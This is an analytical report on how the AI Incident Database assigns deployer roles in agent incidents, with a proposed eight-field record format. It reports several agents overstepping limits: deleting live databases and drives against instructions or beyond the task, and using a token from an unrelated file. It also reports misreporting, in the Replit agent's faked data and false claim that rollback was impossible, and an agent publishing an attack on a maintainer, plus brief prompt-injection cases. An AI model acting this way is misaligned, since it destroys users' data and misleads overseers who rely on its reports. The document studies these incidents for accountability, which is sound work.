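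Such cases were a small part of what was added to the database in mid-2026. Atherton put 11 of the 148 incidents added between May and July in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff, and Atherton warns that these groups partly reflect what editors happened to research.

### Four deletions

Incidents in which an agent deleted data are good for comparison because the harm is much the same each time. The database's deployer field has a different kind of entry for each of the four cases below.

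Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reported, from Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists Replit as both developer and deployer, and Lemkin and SaaStr only as harmed parties.

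Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, someone restored an outdated file describing that infrastructure, and a "destroy" command then removed the DataTalks.Club course platform, its database and its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service later restored a copy. The record lists Anthropic as the developer and Grigorev as the deployer, but its description of the command, which "was allowed to run", doesn't specify who allowed it. Grigorev attributes the deletion to himself in the title of his post, "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS", which the database keeps as *Report 7027* (2026).

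In November 2025, a user known publicly as Tassos M asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a project's cache, and it deleted the entire D: drive. The tool was in Turbo mode, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) lists Google as both developer and deployer, and also lists the user as a deployer.

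PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and backups in April 2026 while an AI agent was working on a test version of its system. The agent was Cursor, a product of Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ticong (2026) reported in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* that the agent had found, in an unrelated file, an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers, and PocketOS and its founder, Jer Crane, as deployers. PocketOS is also a harmed party, along with its customers.

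| Case | Who supplied the agent? | Where was the data? | Who gave the task? | Who is in the deployer field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit | On Replit's platform | Lemkin | Replit |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | In Amazon's cloud | Grigorev | Grigorev |
| Antigravity | Google | On the user's own computer | The user | Google and the user |
| PocketOS | Anysphere, using Anthropic's model | At Railway | Apparently someone at PocketOS | PocketOS and Crane |

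The site's generated sentences do not reliably match these labels. In the Replit record, the sentence includes the "Replit AI agent" among those that "developed and deployed an AI system", although the database's index lists the agent only as an implicated system. The Antigravity sentence leaves the user out of the deployers, but the AI Incident Database's *Tassos M* page shows the user as both deployer and harmed party. Among the records discussed here, these mismatches occur only where one company is both developer and deployer, so they probably result from the way the site builds the sentence rather than from an editor's decision.

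### Do hosting and control explain the labels?

Replit hosted the agent and the platform it worked on, which is a good reason to call Replit a deployer. It could have kept the agent away from live data whatever Lemkin typed. Lemkin has no deployer label, even though he chose the tool and intentionally used it, and either would be enough under the current definition. The incident dates from July 2025, when the database still defined the deployer as whoever was "responsible" for the system, and a user who had forbidden any changes may have seemed a poor fit.

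Treating Google and Anthropic differently is harder to justify. Each company supplied both the agent and its model, and each agent acted with access that came from the user's side. Yet only Google is listed as a deployer. A change of editor or policy is unlikely to explain this, because both records name Atherton as the editor and their numbers are only nine apart. Google arguably took on part of the operation by offering Turbo mode, in which commands run without approval, but the record doesn't mention that mode, and Claude Code also ran a destructive command.

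PocketOS is listed as a deployer, while DataTalks.Club is listed only as a harmed party. The difference may be justified, because Grigorev was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, when the agent destroyed the course platform. The reason for Crane's label is less clear. The incident description doesn't attribute the agent's task to him, so he may be listed because he founded the company and spoke publicly, much as Dietderich may be listed because he signed Sullivan & Cromwell's apology.

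Railway has no role label, although the agent got its access through a token that worked on Railway's systems. Railway also helped recover the data and patched its safeguards afterwards. The definitions exclude Railway because it neither built nor used the AI system. Still, a reader who wanted to prevent another deletion would learn at least as much from Railway's token as from the name of the model.

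Control explains the difference between two records about Instinct, an AI personal assistant from Spear Street Technology. In one, Instinct reportedly sent an email from a user's account without approval, and the AI Incident Database lists the company as developer and the user as deployer. In the other, Instinct reportedly summarised emails it had retained after the user disconnected it from Google, and the database lists the company as a deployer alongside the user. Adding the company makes sense because the user had withdrawn permission and the company still held the emails.

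To be consistent, an editor could list as a deployer anyone who, according to the evidence, ran the environment in which the agent acted, gave it access or gave it the task. The editor would then list Lemkin alongside Replit. Google would remain listed as a deployer only if a source showed that it controlled more than the product's design, because otherwise the same reasoning would make every supplier of an agent a deployer.

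The deployer label is easiest to assign when one company both develops and deploys the agent. OpenAI has both roles in Incident 1604, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because its models were taking part in its own cybersecurity evaluation. The record also lists OpenAI as a harmed party. A similar record about tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute lists the institute as a deployer and OpenAI only as a developer.

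### MJ Rathbun: can an agent be a deployer?

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code submission from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists OpenClaw, software for running agents, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, as the developers. It lists "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and "MJ Rathbun" as the deployers.

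MJ Rathbun appears in both the deployer field and the implicated systems field, whereas the agent in the Replit record looks like a deployer only because of a faulty sentence.

One argument for listing the agent as a deployer is that it chose its target, wrote the post and published it. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a later post by Shambaugh, the operator said they had neither ordered nor reviewed the attack. If the deployer field contained only a human, readers might assume that a human had written the post and used the agent to distribute it. Naming the agent also gives people a name to search for when the operator is unknown.

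But the title and the implicated systems field already serve both purposes. The current guide defines a deployer as a person or organisation. Atherton and McGregor give high priority to moving products and systems out of the deployer field if they are there only because all the fields share one list of names. Calling an agent a deployer also suggests a kind of accountability it cannot have. Nobody can fine MJ Rathbun, suspend it from a profession or make it compensate Shambaugh. Its operator could switch it off, but that would be the operator's action, and the operator may have to answer for it.

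According to the same summary, the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. This matters more for accountability than the agent's name, because the operator is a person who could have acted differently. A researcher who counted deployers in this record would find both the operator and the agent, even though the agent was the operator's tool.

The guide would also replace "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" with a general class, such as "AI agent system deployers", which already appears in several newer records. Shambaugh's later post, held in the AI Incident Database as *Report 6894* (2026), is titled "The Operator Came Forward", but the operator is still unidentified in the incident's description. Both could be true, since the operator could have come forward without giving a name.

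Other entries are ambiguous. The deployers in a ransomware case include JADEPUFFER, described in the incident's title as an "LLM-driven ransomware operator". That description could mean either a criminal who uses a language model or the automated system itself. If it means the system, the same objection applies.

### Meta: bad advice from an internal agent

In the Meta case, from March 2026, an employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum. The Information reported that a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and that the agent posted an answer on the forum without approval. An employee reportedly followed the advice, which was wrong. For nearly two hours, Meta staff could see company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

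The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* lists Meta as developer, deployer and harmed party. Its generated sentence again includes the agent among those that developed and deployed the system, while the database's *Meta internal AI agent* page lists the agent as an implicated system.

Meta is clearly a deployer, since it gave its staff the agent and let the agent post on the forum. The engineer, who intentionally used the agent, also qualifies. The employee who followed the advice is a more doubtful case. That person relied on the agent's output but had not asked the agent for anything, and may not have known that a machine had written the answer.

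The agent posted a message without approval, but a person took the step that exposed the data. An analyst could therefore classify the incident as an agent acting or, in the Agent Incident Registry's terms, as a person acting on an AI's output. The remedies also differ. Requiring approval before the agent posts would have given the engineer a chance to catch the error, while a second check on changes to access rights would have worked even if a colleague had given the same bad advice.

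Listing only Meta seems fair to the employees, because the record has only two reports attached and no employee is publicly known to have broken a rule. But readers then can't tell from the role fields that anyone other than the agent did anything.

### Binance: who deploys a hijacked tool?

Incident 1817 in the AI Incident Database concerns the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the autumn of 2026. In November, The Record reported that the FBI had blamed North Korea. The hackers reportedly used an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The database lists the Government of North Korea and "North Korean threat actors" as deployers. It lists Binance only as a harmed party and identifies the developer only by a general class, "AI software developers".

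The label follows from the definition, which covers attackers who intentionally use a system. But Binance also meets the definition, since it had presumably selected or at least authorised the tool before the attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the victim's use of AI, not the attackers', was new. A reader of the role fields would get the opposite impression, that North Korea had used its own AI system in the theft.

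The database handles similar cases differently. In one, an attacker reportedly exploited an automated system that the coding company Cline used to sort user reports, and then published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. The database lists Cline as a deployer, alongside "Threat actors", and also as a harmed party. In another, someone on X reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. The database lists both the bot's owner, Bankr, and the person who sent the message as deployers.

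Leaving Binance off the list hides a question that other exchanges need to ask about how much an internal tool could do for anyone who got hold of it. Adding Binance has a drawback, because a flat list would put a victim next to the thief as if they had worked together, so the description would have to explain the difference. Listing Binance would not mean that it was at fault. The North Korean label needs similar caution because it reflects a government agency's accusation, not a court's finding.

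### Agency law and employer liability

In agency law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. If a buyer for a shop orders 100 chairs within the limits the shop has set, the buyer has actual authority and the shop must pay for them. A principal can also be bound by apparent authority, when its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. If the buyer had no authority but the shop knowingly keeps the chairs, the shop may have ratified the order.

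An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument. On this view, the hotel group cancelled the bookings itself, using software. Guests with a contract could claim for breach without proving who made the mistake.

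The rules on apparent authority are a useful comparison when an AI agent makes a deal. A guest who accepts a plausible discount from a hotel's AI booking agent has a reasonable argument that the hotel must honour it. Someone who coaxes a dealer's chatbot into selling a car for $1 has a much weaker argument, since nobody could reasonably think the dealer meant it.

Employer liability covers harm to outsiders, and it can apply even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival bus anyway and overturned it. The company was liable because the driver was doing his job, although in a forbidden way. An employer is usually not liable if the employee was acting purely for private reasons.

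By analogy, a company could not avoid a customer's claim simply by showing that it had told its agent to change nothing. Some labels in the AI Incident Database reflect similar reasoning. In a case where a defence contractor's "personal" coding agent reportedly sent US Defense Department credentials to an outside website, the database lists Accenture as well as "Accenture employees" among the deployers. Naming the company would be reasonable if it had allowed the agent, but the label cannot establish that Accenture was legally liable.

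### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerns a small dispute over an airfare. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction after flying, but Air Canada refused.

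British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected the argument. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

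Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. He held the airline responsible for its own carelessness and did not treat the chatbot as an employee whose wrong the airline was liable for.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves open whether Air Canada could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier, which was not a party to the case. The chatbot also gave an answer but took no action, so it would not count as an agent under the database's test. Moffatt does show that "the software did it" is a weak argument when a company uses it against its own customer. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

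### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Employer liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, such as careless driving. Software has no legal duties, so it cannot be careless in the legal sense. A court that applied the rule literally would find no wrong for which the employer could be liable. Unless courts or legislators extended the rule to machines, an injured outsider would have to show that the organisation itself was careless or that the product was defective.

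It is also unclear who the employer would be. The hotel group gives the agent its tasks, but the model company trained it and may be able to change its behaviour for thousands of customers overnight. English law dealt with a similar problem in the 1940s, in *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith*. A harbour board had hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone. The contract made the driver the hirer's servant during the hire, but the board was still liable because it had kept control over how he worked the crane. Likewise, a contract that makes the customer responsible for an agent might not protect the supplier from an outsider's claim. But control over an agent is more divided than control over a crane driver, because the customer often writes the detailed instructions and grants the permissions.

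An employee can explain under oath what happened and why. AI agents also generate explanations, which news reports tend to quote as confessions, but these come from the same system whose reliability is in question. Replit's agent generated text about "panicking". According to the AI Incident Database, it also generated a false statement that the deleted data could not be restored. Windows Central reported that when the Antigravity user asked the agent whether it had ever had permission to delete the drive, its output was "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that". Logs of the commands, permissions and instructions would be much better evidence.

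An agent also cannot bear any of the consequences. The court in the Mata case could penalise two lawyers as well as their firm, and the prospect of a penalty may make other lawyers more careful. If the hotel's clerk had cancelled the bookings by hand, the group could have disciplined the clerk. When an agent cancels them, the people and organisations involved must bear all the accountability, and they may disagree about how to divide it.

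### Who should answer for the harm?

The first reason to hold the organisation answerable is that it chose to delegate. The hotel group saves money by letting an agent change bookings, and it decides whether the agent can cancel 300 of them without approval. The guests know the group's name and have a contract with it, but they may never find out whose model it used. If the organisation has to pay when something goes wrong, it has a reason to limit the agent's permissions beforehand.

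A small organisation can reasonably reply that it could not inspect the model and had no warning of what it would do. Crane, writing as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". He had an interest in blaming others, but his complaint has some merit, because few companies would expect a tool working on a test system to take a token from an unrelated file and use it on live data.

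The main argument for holding the supplier answerable is that it sees failures across all its customers and can make the product require confirmation before deleting anything. Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes, and a customer can hardly do more through instructions alone, but the product still let the agent make them.

However, "the supplier" can be several companies. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic made the model, Anysphere made the product and Railway accepted the token. A model company usually can't see which files a customer has left accessible to an agent. Making it pay for every deletion could also discourage customers from keeping separate backups, which also protect against human mistakes.

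Holding the user answerable makes most sense when the user intended the harm, as the Binance hackers did, or ignored an obvious safeguard. Tom's Hardware attributed the DataTalks.Club deletion to improper supervision, in an article archived as the AI Incident Database's *Report 7028* (2026). But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left little time for supervision. An employee who gives an ordinary instruction to a tool the employer provided has little control over its permissions, and blaming that employee would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

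When an agent harms outsiders, the organisation seems the right party to hold responsible first, because the victims can find it and it chose to let software act in its name. It should then be able to recover some or all of the cost from a supplier whose product violated a clear restriction or lacked a basic safeguard. Users should be personally responsible if they meant to cause harm or knowingly bypassed a check. This approach doesn't help when there is no organisation, as may be the case with MJ Rathbun, where the operator is the obvious person to answer for the harm. It also doesn't settle a dispute like the one over Antigravity, in which the only known victim was the user.

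How the loss should be divided depends on details that the role fields omit. PocketOS's customers could hold PocketOS responsible whatever the cause. Whether PocketOS should bear the loss depends on who created the token, whether Railway had made clear how much the token could do, and whether Cursor had a setting that would have stopped the agent from using it.

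## What should a record of an AI agent incident contain?

The AI Incident Database has no field for who created the access token in the PocketOS case or what that token allowed. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams proposed richer records for incidents involving AI agents. The teams mostly wanted to explain why an agent failed or how an attacker got in, but each proposal also covers some of who did what.

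### Causes and the logs that would reveal them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors exist before anyone gives the agent a task. They include training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

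The invented hotel agent that cancelled 300 real bookings could have failed for reasons in all three groups at once:

| Possible cause | Group | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The product had no check on bulk cancellations | System | Scaffolding logs and design documents |
| The clerk never explained what a duplicate was | Contextual | The clerk's exact instruction |
| The agent had more access than the task needed | Contextual | The booking tool's access settings |
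| The agent treated a shared surname as proof of a duplicate | Cognitive | The model's written reasoning and the commands it ran |

The first cause traces back to the company that built the product, the second to the clerk, and the third to the IT manager. The fourth is harder to trace to anyone, although the company that developed the model could probably do the most about it. The agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, it does not always match the process that produced the action.

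The framework's three groups have no separate place for supervision or for the organisation's influence. The framework draws on methods from aviation, where one widely used scheme has separate levels for "unsafe supervision" and for the organisation's influence. If the hotel had told a manager to review the agent's changes each evening and the manager had stopped doing so, an analyst would have no obvious place to record this.

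### Authority, delegation and the harmful step

Pustozerova and a co-editor, who gathered the views of 23 experts, list 17 elements for reports on AI agents whose security has been compromised. The most useful idea in the list is to record what an agent could do by design separately from what it did. The list separates "theoretical autonomy", the independence the agent's designers allowed, from "effective autonomy", the independence it exercised during the incident. It also separates the tools the agent could reach from those it used.

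Suppose the hotel's agent needed approval for large batches of cancellations, and the clerk clicked "approve" without reading the list. The agent would have had less effective autonomy than one that cancelled everything on its own, and the clerk would have had a chance to prevent the harm.

They also want the record to show the whole chain of delegation, back to the person or agent that started the task, and the identity the agent acted under. If the hotel's agent used the clerk's login, the booking system would show 300 cancellations under the clerk's name, and an editor who saw only that log might conclude that the clerk had made them by hand. The agent's memory matters too, because someone could plant a false entry in it weeks before it does any damage, and the person who gave the latest instruction might have had nothing to do with it.

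Kumar and colleagues separate incidents in which an agent acted from those in which a person acted on an AI system's output. In their registry, an agent counts as acting if it makes the consequential request with no human choice in between. They judge its autonomy by the authority it used in the event, not by the product's advertising. But the registry gives each record only one causal role, which doesn't fit a case like Meta's, where an agent posted bad advice and an employee then followed it. A better record would list both the agent's post and the employee's action.

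The reporting template from Sidhu and colleagues handles uncertainty by letting reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and submit initial, follow-up and final reports. It has separate entries for a system's intended and actual use, and its list of contributing factors includes user behaviour, organisational context and gaps in policy. Yet it has no field for the organisation that built or deployed the system. Reporters state their own role and affiliation, but a user could tick "organisational context" as a factor without identifying the organisation.

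### Eight fields

The following set of fields is original to this report. It combines parts of the four proposals with fields for facts that were missing from the cases in earlier sections, and none of the researchers has endorsed it.

| Field | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the model? | The company or group whose model the agent ran on |
| Who built the agent? | Whoever turned the model into a product or workflow |
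| Who approved its use? | Whoever decided to allow it, or "nobody" if a source shows that no one decided |
| Who set its permissions? | Whoever gave it access to data and tools, including through a default setting |
| Who gave the instruction? | The person or organisation at the start of the chain of delegation, and the task |
| Who was to supervise? | Whoever had the job of approving steps or checking results |
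| What did the agent do? | The steps it took, and whether the agent or a person took the harmful one |
| Who could have stopped it? | Whoever controlled a safeguard that a source identifies |

Each entry lists its source and is marked "established", "alleged" or "unknown". "Established" means an official body has found the fact, both sides confirm it, or a party has stated it about itself in a way that doesn't help its own case. "Alleged" means a source makes the claim but it doesn't meet that standard. "Unknown" means the editor looked and found nothing. The "established" mark is consistent with Atherton and McGregor's advice to state an admitted event directly while staying cautious about contested causes.

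The marks apply to facts, not to fault. An established entry in the last field means that someone had the means to prevent the harm. A court would have to decide separately whether that person had a legal duty to do so.

The agent belongs in only one of the eight fields, the one for what it did, and among the implicated systems. It can't be the answer to any question beginning with "who". If one agent passes a task to another, the editor follows the chain back to a person or organisation. For MJ Rathbun, the editor would enter an operator whose identity is unknown, and would not enter the agent's name instead.

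### The fields applied to Replit

The Replit deletion is an unusually good test because the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed what the agent did to the database. According to Fortune, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible.

The sources also largely agree on how the agent could do so. At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr's account calls the agent's direct access to live data the biggest problem, though it says SaaStr may have been partly at fault. Masad said Replit had begun separating the databases automatically "to prevent this categorically", The Stack reported.

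The model's supplier is less certain. Replit (2025) announced in May that its agent now used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, but the deletion came about eight weeks later, and none of these sources confirms which model ran in Lemkin's session.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) gives Lemkin's account, drawing on his posts, and was written before Replit had commented.

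| Field | Entry | Mark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Not confirmed for this session; Anthropic in May 2025 | Unknown | Replit |
| Agent's builder | Replit | Established | Fortune |
| Approved its use | Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder | Established | The Register |
| Set its permissions | Replit, through the shared database | Established | heise online, SaaStr |
| Gave the instruction | Lemkin, who asked the agent to build software | Established | The Register |
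| | Lemkin, who also told it to change nothing without permission | Alleged | The Register |
| Was to supervise | No one identified | Unknown | None found |
| What the agent did | Deleted live data; the agent took the harmful step | Established | Fortune |
| | Invented data and wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible | Alleged | The Register |
| Could have stopped it | Replit, by separating the databases | Established | The Stack |

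The AI Incident Database lists Replit, but not Lemkin, as a deployer. The eight fields show that Lemkin chose the tool and gave it the task, while Replit decided what the tool could access. That explains why someone might call either of them a deployer, and why the choice of label matters less than the permissions.

Giving each entry its own source also exposes disagreements. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the data loss permanent, but Fortune and The Register reported that Lemkin recovered the data. In The Register, Lemkin's much-quoted remark that he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something follows a passage about invented records. It probably refers to those records, so an editor shouldn't cite it as evidence of the order to freeze the code.

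The supervision cell stays empty because Lemkin, the obvious person to watch the agent, may have been away when the database disappeared. In one post, he raised the possibility that this happened between sessions. If the agent was working while he was away, it matters whether Replit had told users that agents could do so, but the sources don't establish whether it had.

The fields also don't show why the agent ran the command. Fortune reported that the agent described "panicking" at empty query results, which would suggest a cognitive error. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", a contextual factor that may explain the false statement about the rollback. The shared database was a design factor. A log of commands and results would show whether an empty result came just before the deletion.

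### The fields applied to a law clerk's use of ChatGPT

The same fields can describe an employee's misuse of a chatbot, although a chatbot that only writes text needs no permission to act. The Utah brief is a suitable test because the court's opinion contains details that news reports often omit. All entries below come from that opinion.

| Field | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | OpenAI | Established |
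| System's builder | OpenAI | Established |
| Approved its use | Nobody; the firm had no AI policy | Established |
| | The two lawyers did not know about the use | Alleged |
| Set its permissions | Does not apply | |
| Gave the instruction | An unlicensed law clerk | Alleged |
| Was to supervise | Richard Bednar, who signed the petition | Established |
| What the system did | Generated a false citation; a person took the harmful step by filing it | Established |
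| Could have stopped it | Bednar, by checking the cases | Established |

An editor who reads "deployer" strictly would list only the clerk. The fuller record also includes the lawyer whom the court sanctioned and the firm's lack of a policy, without broadening the meaning of "deployer".

The marks show that two lawyers facing sanctions were the source of the statement that the clerk used ChatGPT without their knowledge. The statement may well be true, and the court appears to have accepted it, but it helped their case. The admission that the firm had no policy did little to help them. A record with a single "alleged" for the whole sentence would not show this difference.

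Judging by the earlier account, even this opinion leaves out whose ChatGPT account the clerk used, what the clerk typed, and whether anyone had warned the clerk that chatbots invent cases.

Most records would have more gaps. For Zachariah Crabill, the approval cell would be "unknown". His boss, to whom he reportedly sent the draft, would go in the supervision cell, marked "alleged". For Sullivan & Cromwell, the model's supplier and the person who used it would both be "unknown". The firm's statement that it had training requirements would be marked "alleged" because it supports the firm's defence.

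### Public sources lack the facts

The first objection to this design is that editors could rarely complete it. Ezell and colleagues note that databases built on news reports contain no activity logs, system details or information about tools. Kumar and colleagues tried to record some of these facts and mostly failed. The level of tool access is unknown in all 487 of their records, and in 390 (80%) the sources do not report whether a safeguard worked. The researchers left such fields out of their main analysis.

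This is largely right, and the permissions field would probably be the least complete. Replit's cell has an entry because its chief executive publicly answered a customer's complaint. Few companies will do that, and even technical disclosures can omit important details. Public advisories on the email attack that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot described the method but not why the system followed the instructions in the email.

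Recording "unknown" is better than leaving a field blank, because a reader could take a blank to mean that the employer had no part in using the agent. Unknown entries also show journalists and regulators which questions remain open. Researchers should not count "unknown" as "nobody", and they should avoid calculating percentages from a field that is mostly unknown.

Some of the missing facts can be recovered for only a short time. In 2025, Anthropic normally deleted organisations' inputs and outputs after 30 days, though it could keep them for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers could arrange for nothing to be stored. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, and those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues say that six months may be too short when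 an attacker tampers with an agent gradually. An editor who starts a record a year after an incident may therefore find that nobody can supply the missing facts.

### More fields mean more work and more disagreement

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Filling eight fields for each would have required 1,184 entries, each with a source and a mark, from a project that names two incident editors. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that too much administrative work can itself cause failures. An editor in a hurry might fill fields by guessing, which would be worse than leaving them out.

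Restricting the full set to agent incidents would solve most of this problem. Only 11 of the 148 were in Atherton's group for agentic and related incidents, so the editors would have needed 88 entries. They could use the minimal version below for misuse of chatbots inside institutions. They could also follow Sidhu and colleagues' advice to collect only what is reasonably available at first and add the rest when a court filing or company statement appears.

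Disagreement is harder to reduce. If two editors had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each field, they would agree on all eight in only 43% of records (0.9⁸), compared with 73% for three fields. This calculation overstates the problem for a researcher who needs only one or two of the fields. Editors may also agree more easily on who selected, authorised, operated or used a system than on who was its "deployer", a label that currently combines all four roles.

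Nobody has tested whether they would. Two editors could independently code the same 50 agent incidents with the current labels and with the eight fields, and compare the results. They would probably agree on "Who built the agent?", since the answer is usually public. They would probably agree least on "Who could have stopped it?", because almost anyone might have prevented an incident with enough foresight. Requiring a source that identifies a specific safeguard limits the guesswork, but the field will then omit companies that repair their products without announcing it.

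### Detailed records may deter disclosure

Masad's admission changes several Replit entries from "alleged" to "established". A company that said nothing would get a softer record, so its lawyers could reasonably advise silence. Ezell and colleagues note that unclear liability can discourage organisations from reporting incidents in full, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting.

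European aviation shows that a duty to report need not have this effect. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, its rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, avoid punishing the reporter, and require identifying details to be removed. This is good evidence that a regulator could collect detailed accounts, but it doesn't help the AI Incident Database much, because the database can't offer such protection.

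The database could reduce companies' incentive to stay silent by recording their repairs next to their admissions. A reader would then see that Replit had accepted a failure and changed its product. The design would still discourage some admissions, which seems a real drawback.

Privacy is easier to protect, because the public record doesn't need most of the sensitive material. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs, the model's version and a description of the tools in the incident report, and have developers and deployers keep full prompts and complete logs in case an investigator requests them. The eight fields need even less than that report. For PocketOS, an editor would record who created the access token and what it allowed, but never the token itself. Pustozerova and colleagues, however, reasonably include authentication tokens among the evidence relevant to a security report.

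Removing a name may not make a person anonymous. "A law clerk" still identifies someone if the firm has only one. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore prefer standardised reports without narrative text, in categories broad enough to contain many incidents. Such reports would suit a confidential reporting system. In a public database, the link to a news story or court opinion would undo most of the protection, so editors should leave out a junior employee's details when the reader doesn't need them.

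Mandatory reporting can also be abused. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who triggers an incident at a company because the company must then report it and may reveal confidential information. This is another reason to keep the evidence a company must preserve separate from the facts it must publish.

### Old records become harder to compare

The database has passed Incident 1800, so adding eight fields to every record would take roughly 14,000 entries, more than the editors could realistically complete. If they used the fields only for new incidents, a researcher in 2028 might wrongly conclude that approvals by employers became common in 2027, because nobody had recorded them before.

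The simplest protection is to keep the existing fields and add the new ones beside them. Older records would be marked "not coded" in the new fields rather than "unknown", because no editor has looked for the answer. A chart of the new fields would then start on the date they came into use.

A researcher could also infer the old label from the new fields, since whoever approved the use has selected or authorised the system, and whoever gave the instruction has normally used it. For Replit, this method would make Lemkin a deployer, but the actual record doesn't list him as one. The inferred label follows the current definition, so it may differ from what an editor entered in 2025. The editors could measure the difference by recoding a random sample of older agent incidents. A sample of 100 would take 800 entries, which is a lot of work but possible.

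### A minimal version

If eight fields are too many, three questions would keep much of the benefit. The existing fields already cover the developer and usually the user.

| Question | Replit | Utah brief |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the use? | Lemkin (established) | Nobody; the firm had no policy (established) |
| Who set the agent's permissions or, for a chatbot, was to check its output? | Replit (established) | Bednar (established) |
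| Did the system or a person take the harmful step? | The system (established) | A person (established) |

The answers would fit in the database's existing editor's note, so the site would need no new software. If editors always used the same wording, researchers could extract the answers with a simple program. At the mid-2026 rate, editors would have had to write 33 answers over three months to cover the 11 incidents in Atherton's agent group.

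The minimal version leaves out a separate entry for the model's supplier and the question of who could have stopped the incident. Omitting the supplier matters in cases like PocketOS, where one company supplied the model and another built the agent. Omitting the question matters less, because its answer depends more than the others on an editor's judgement. In the DataTalks.Club record, a destructive command "was allowed to run". Even three questions would improve that record, because the editor would have to enter who allowed the command or mark the answer as unknown.
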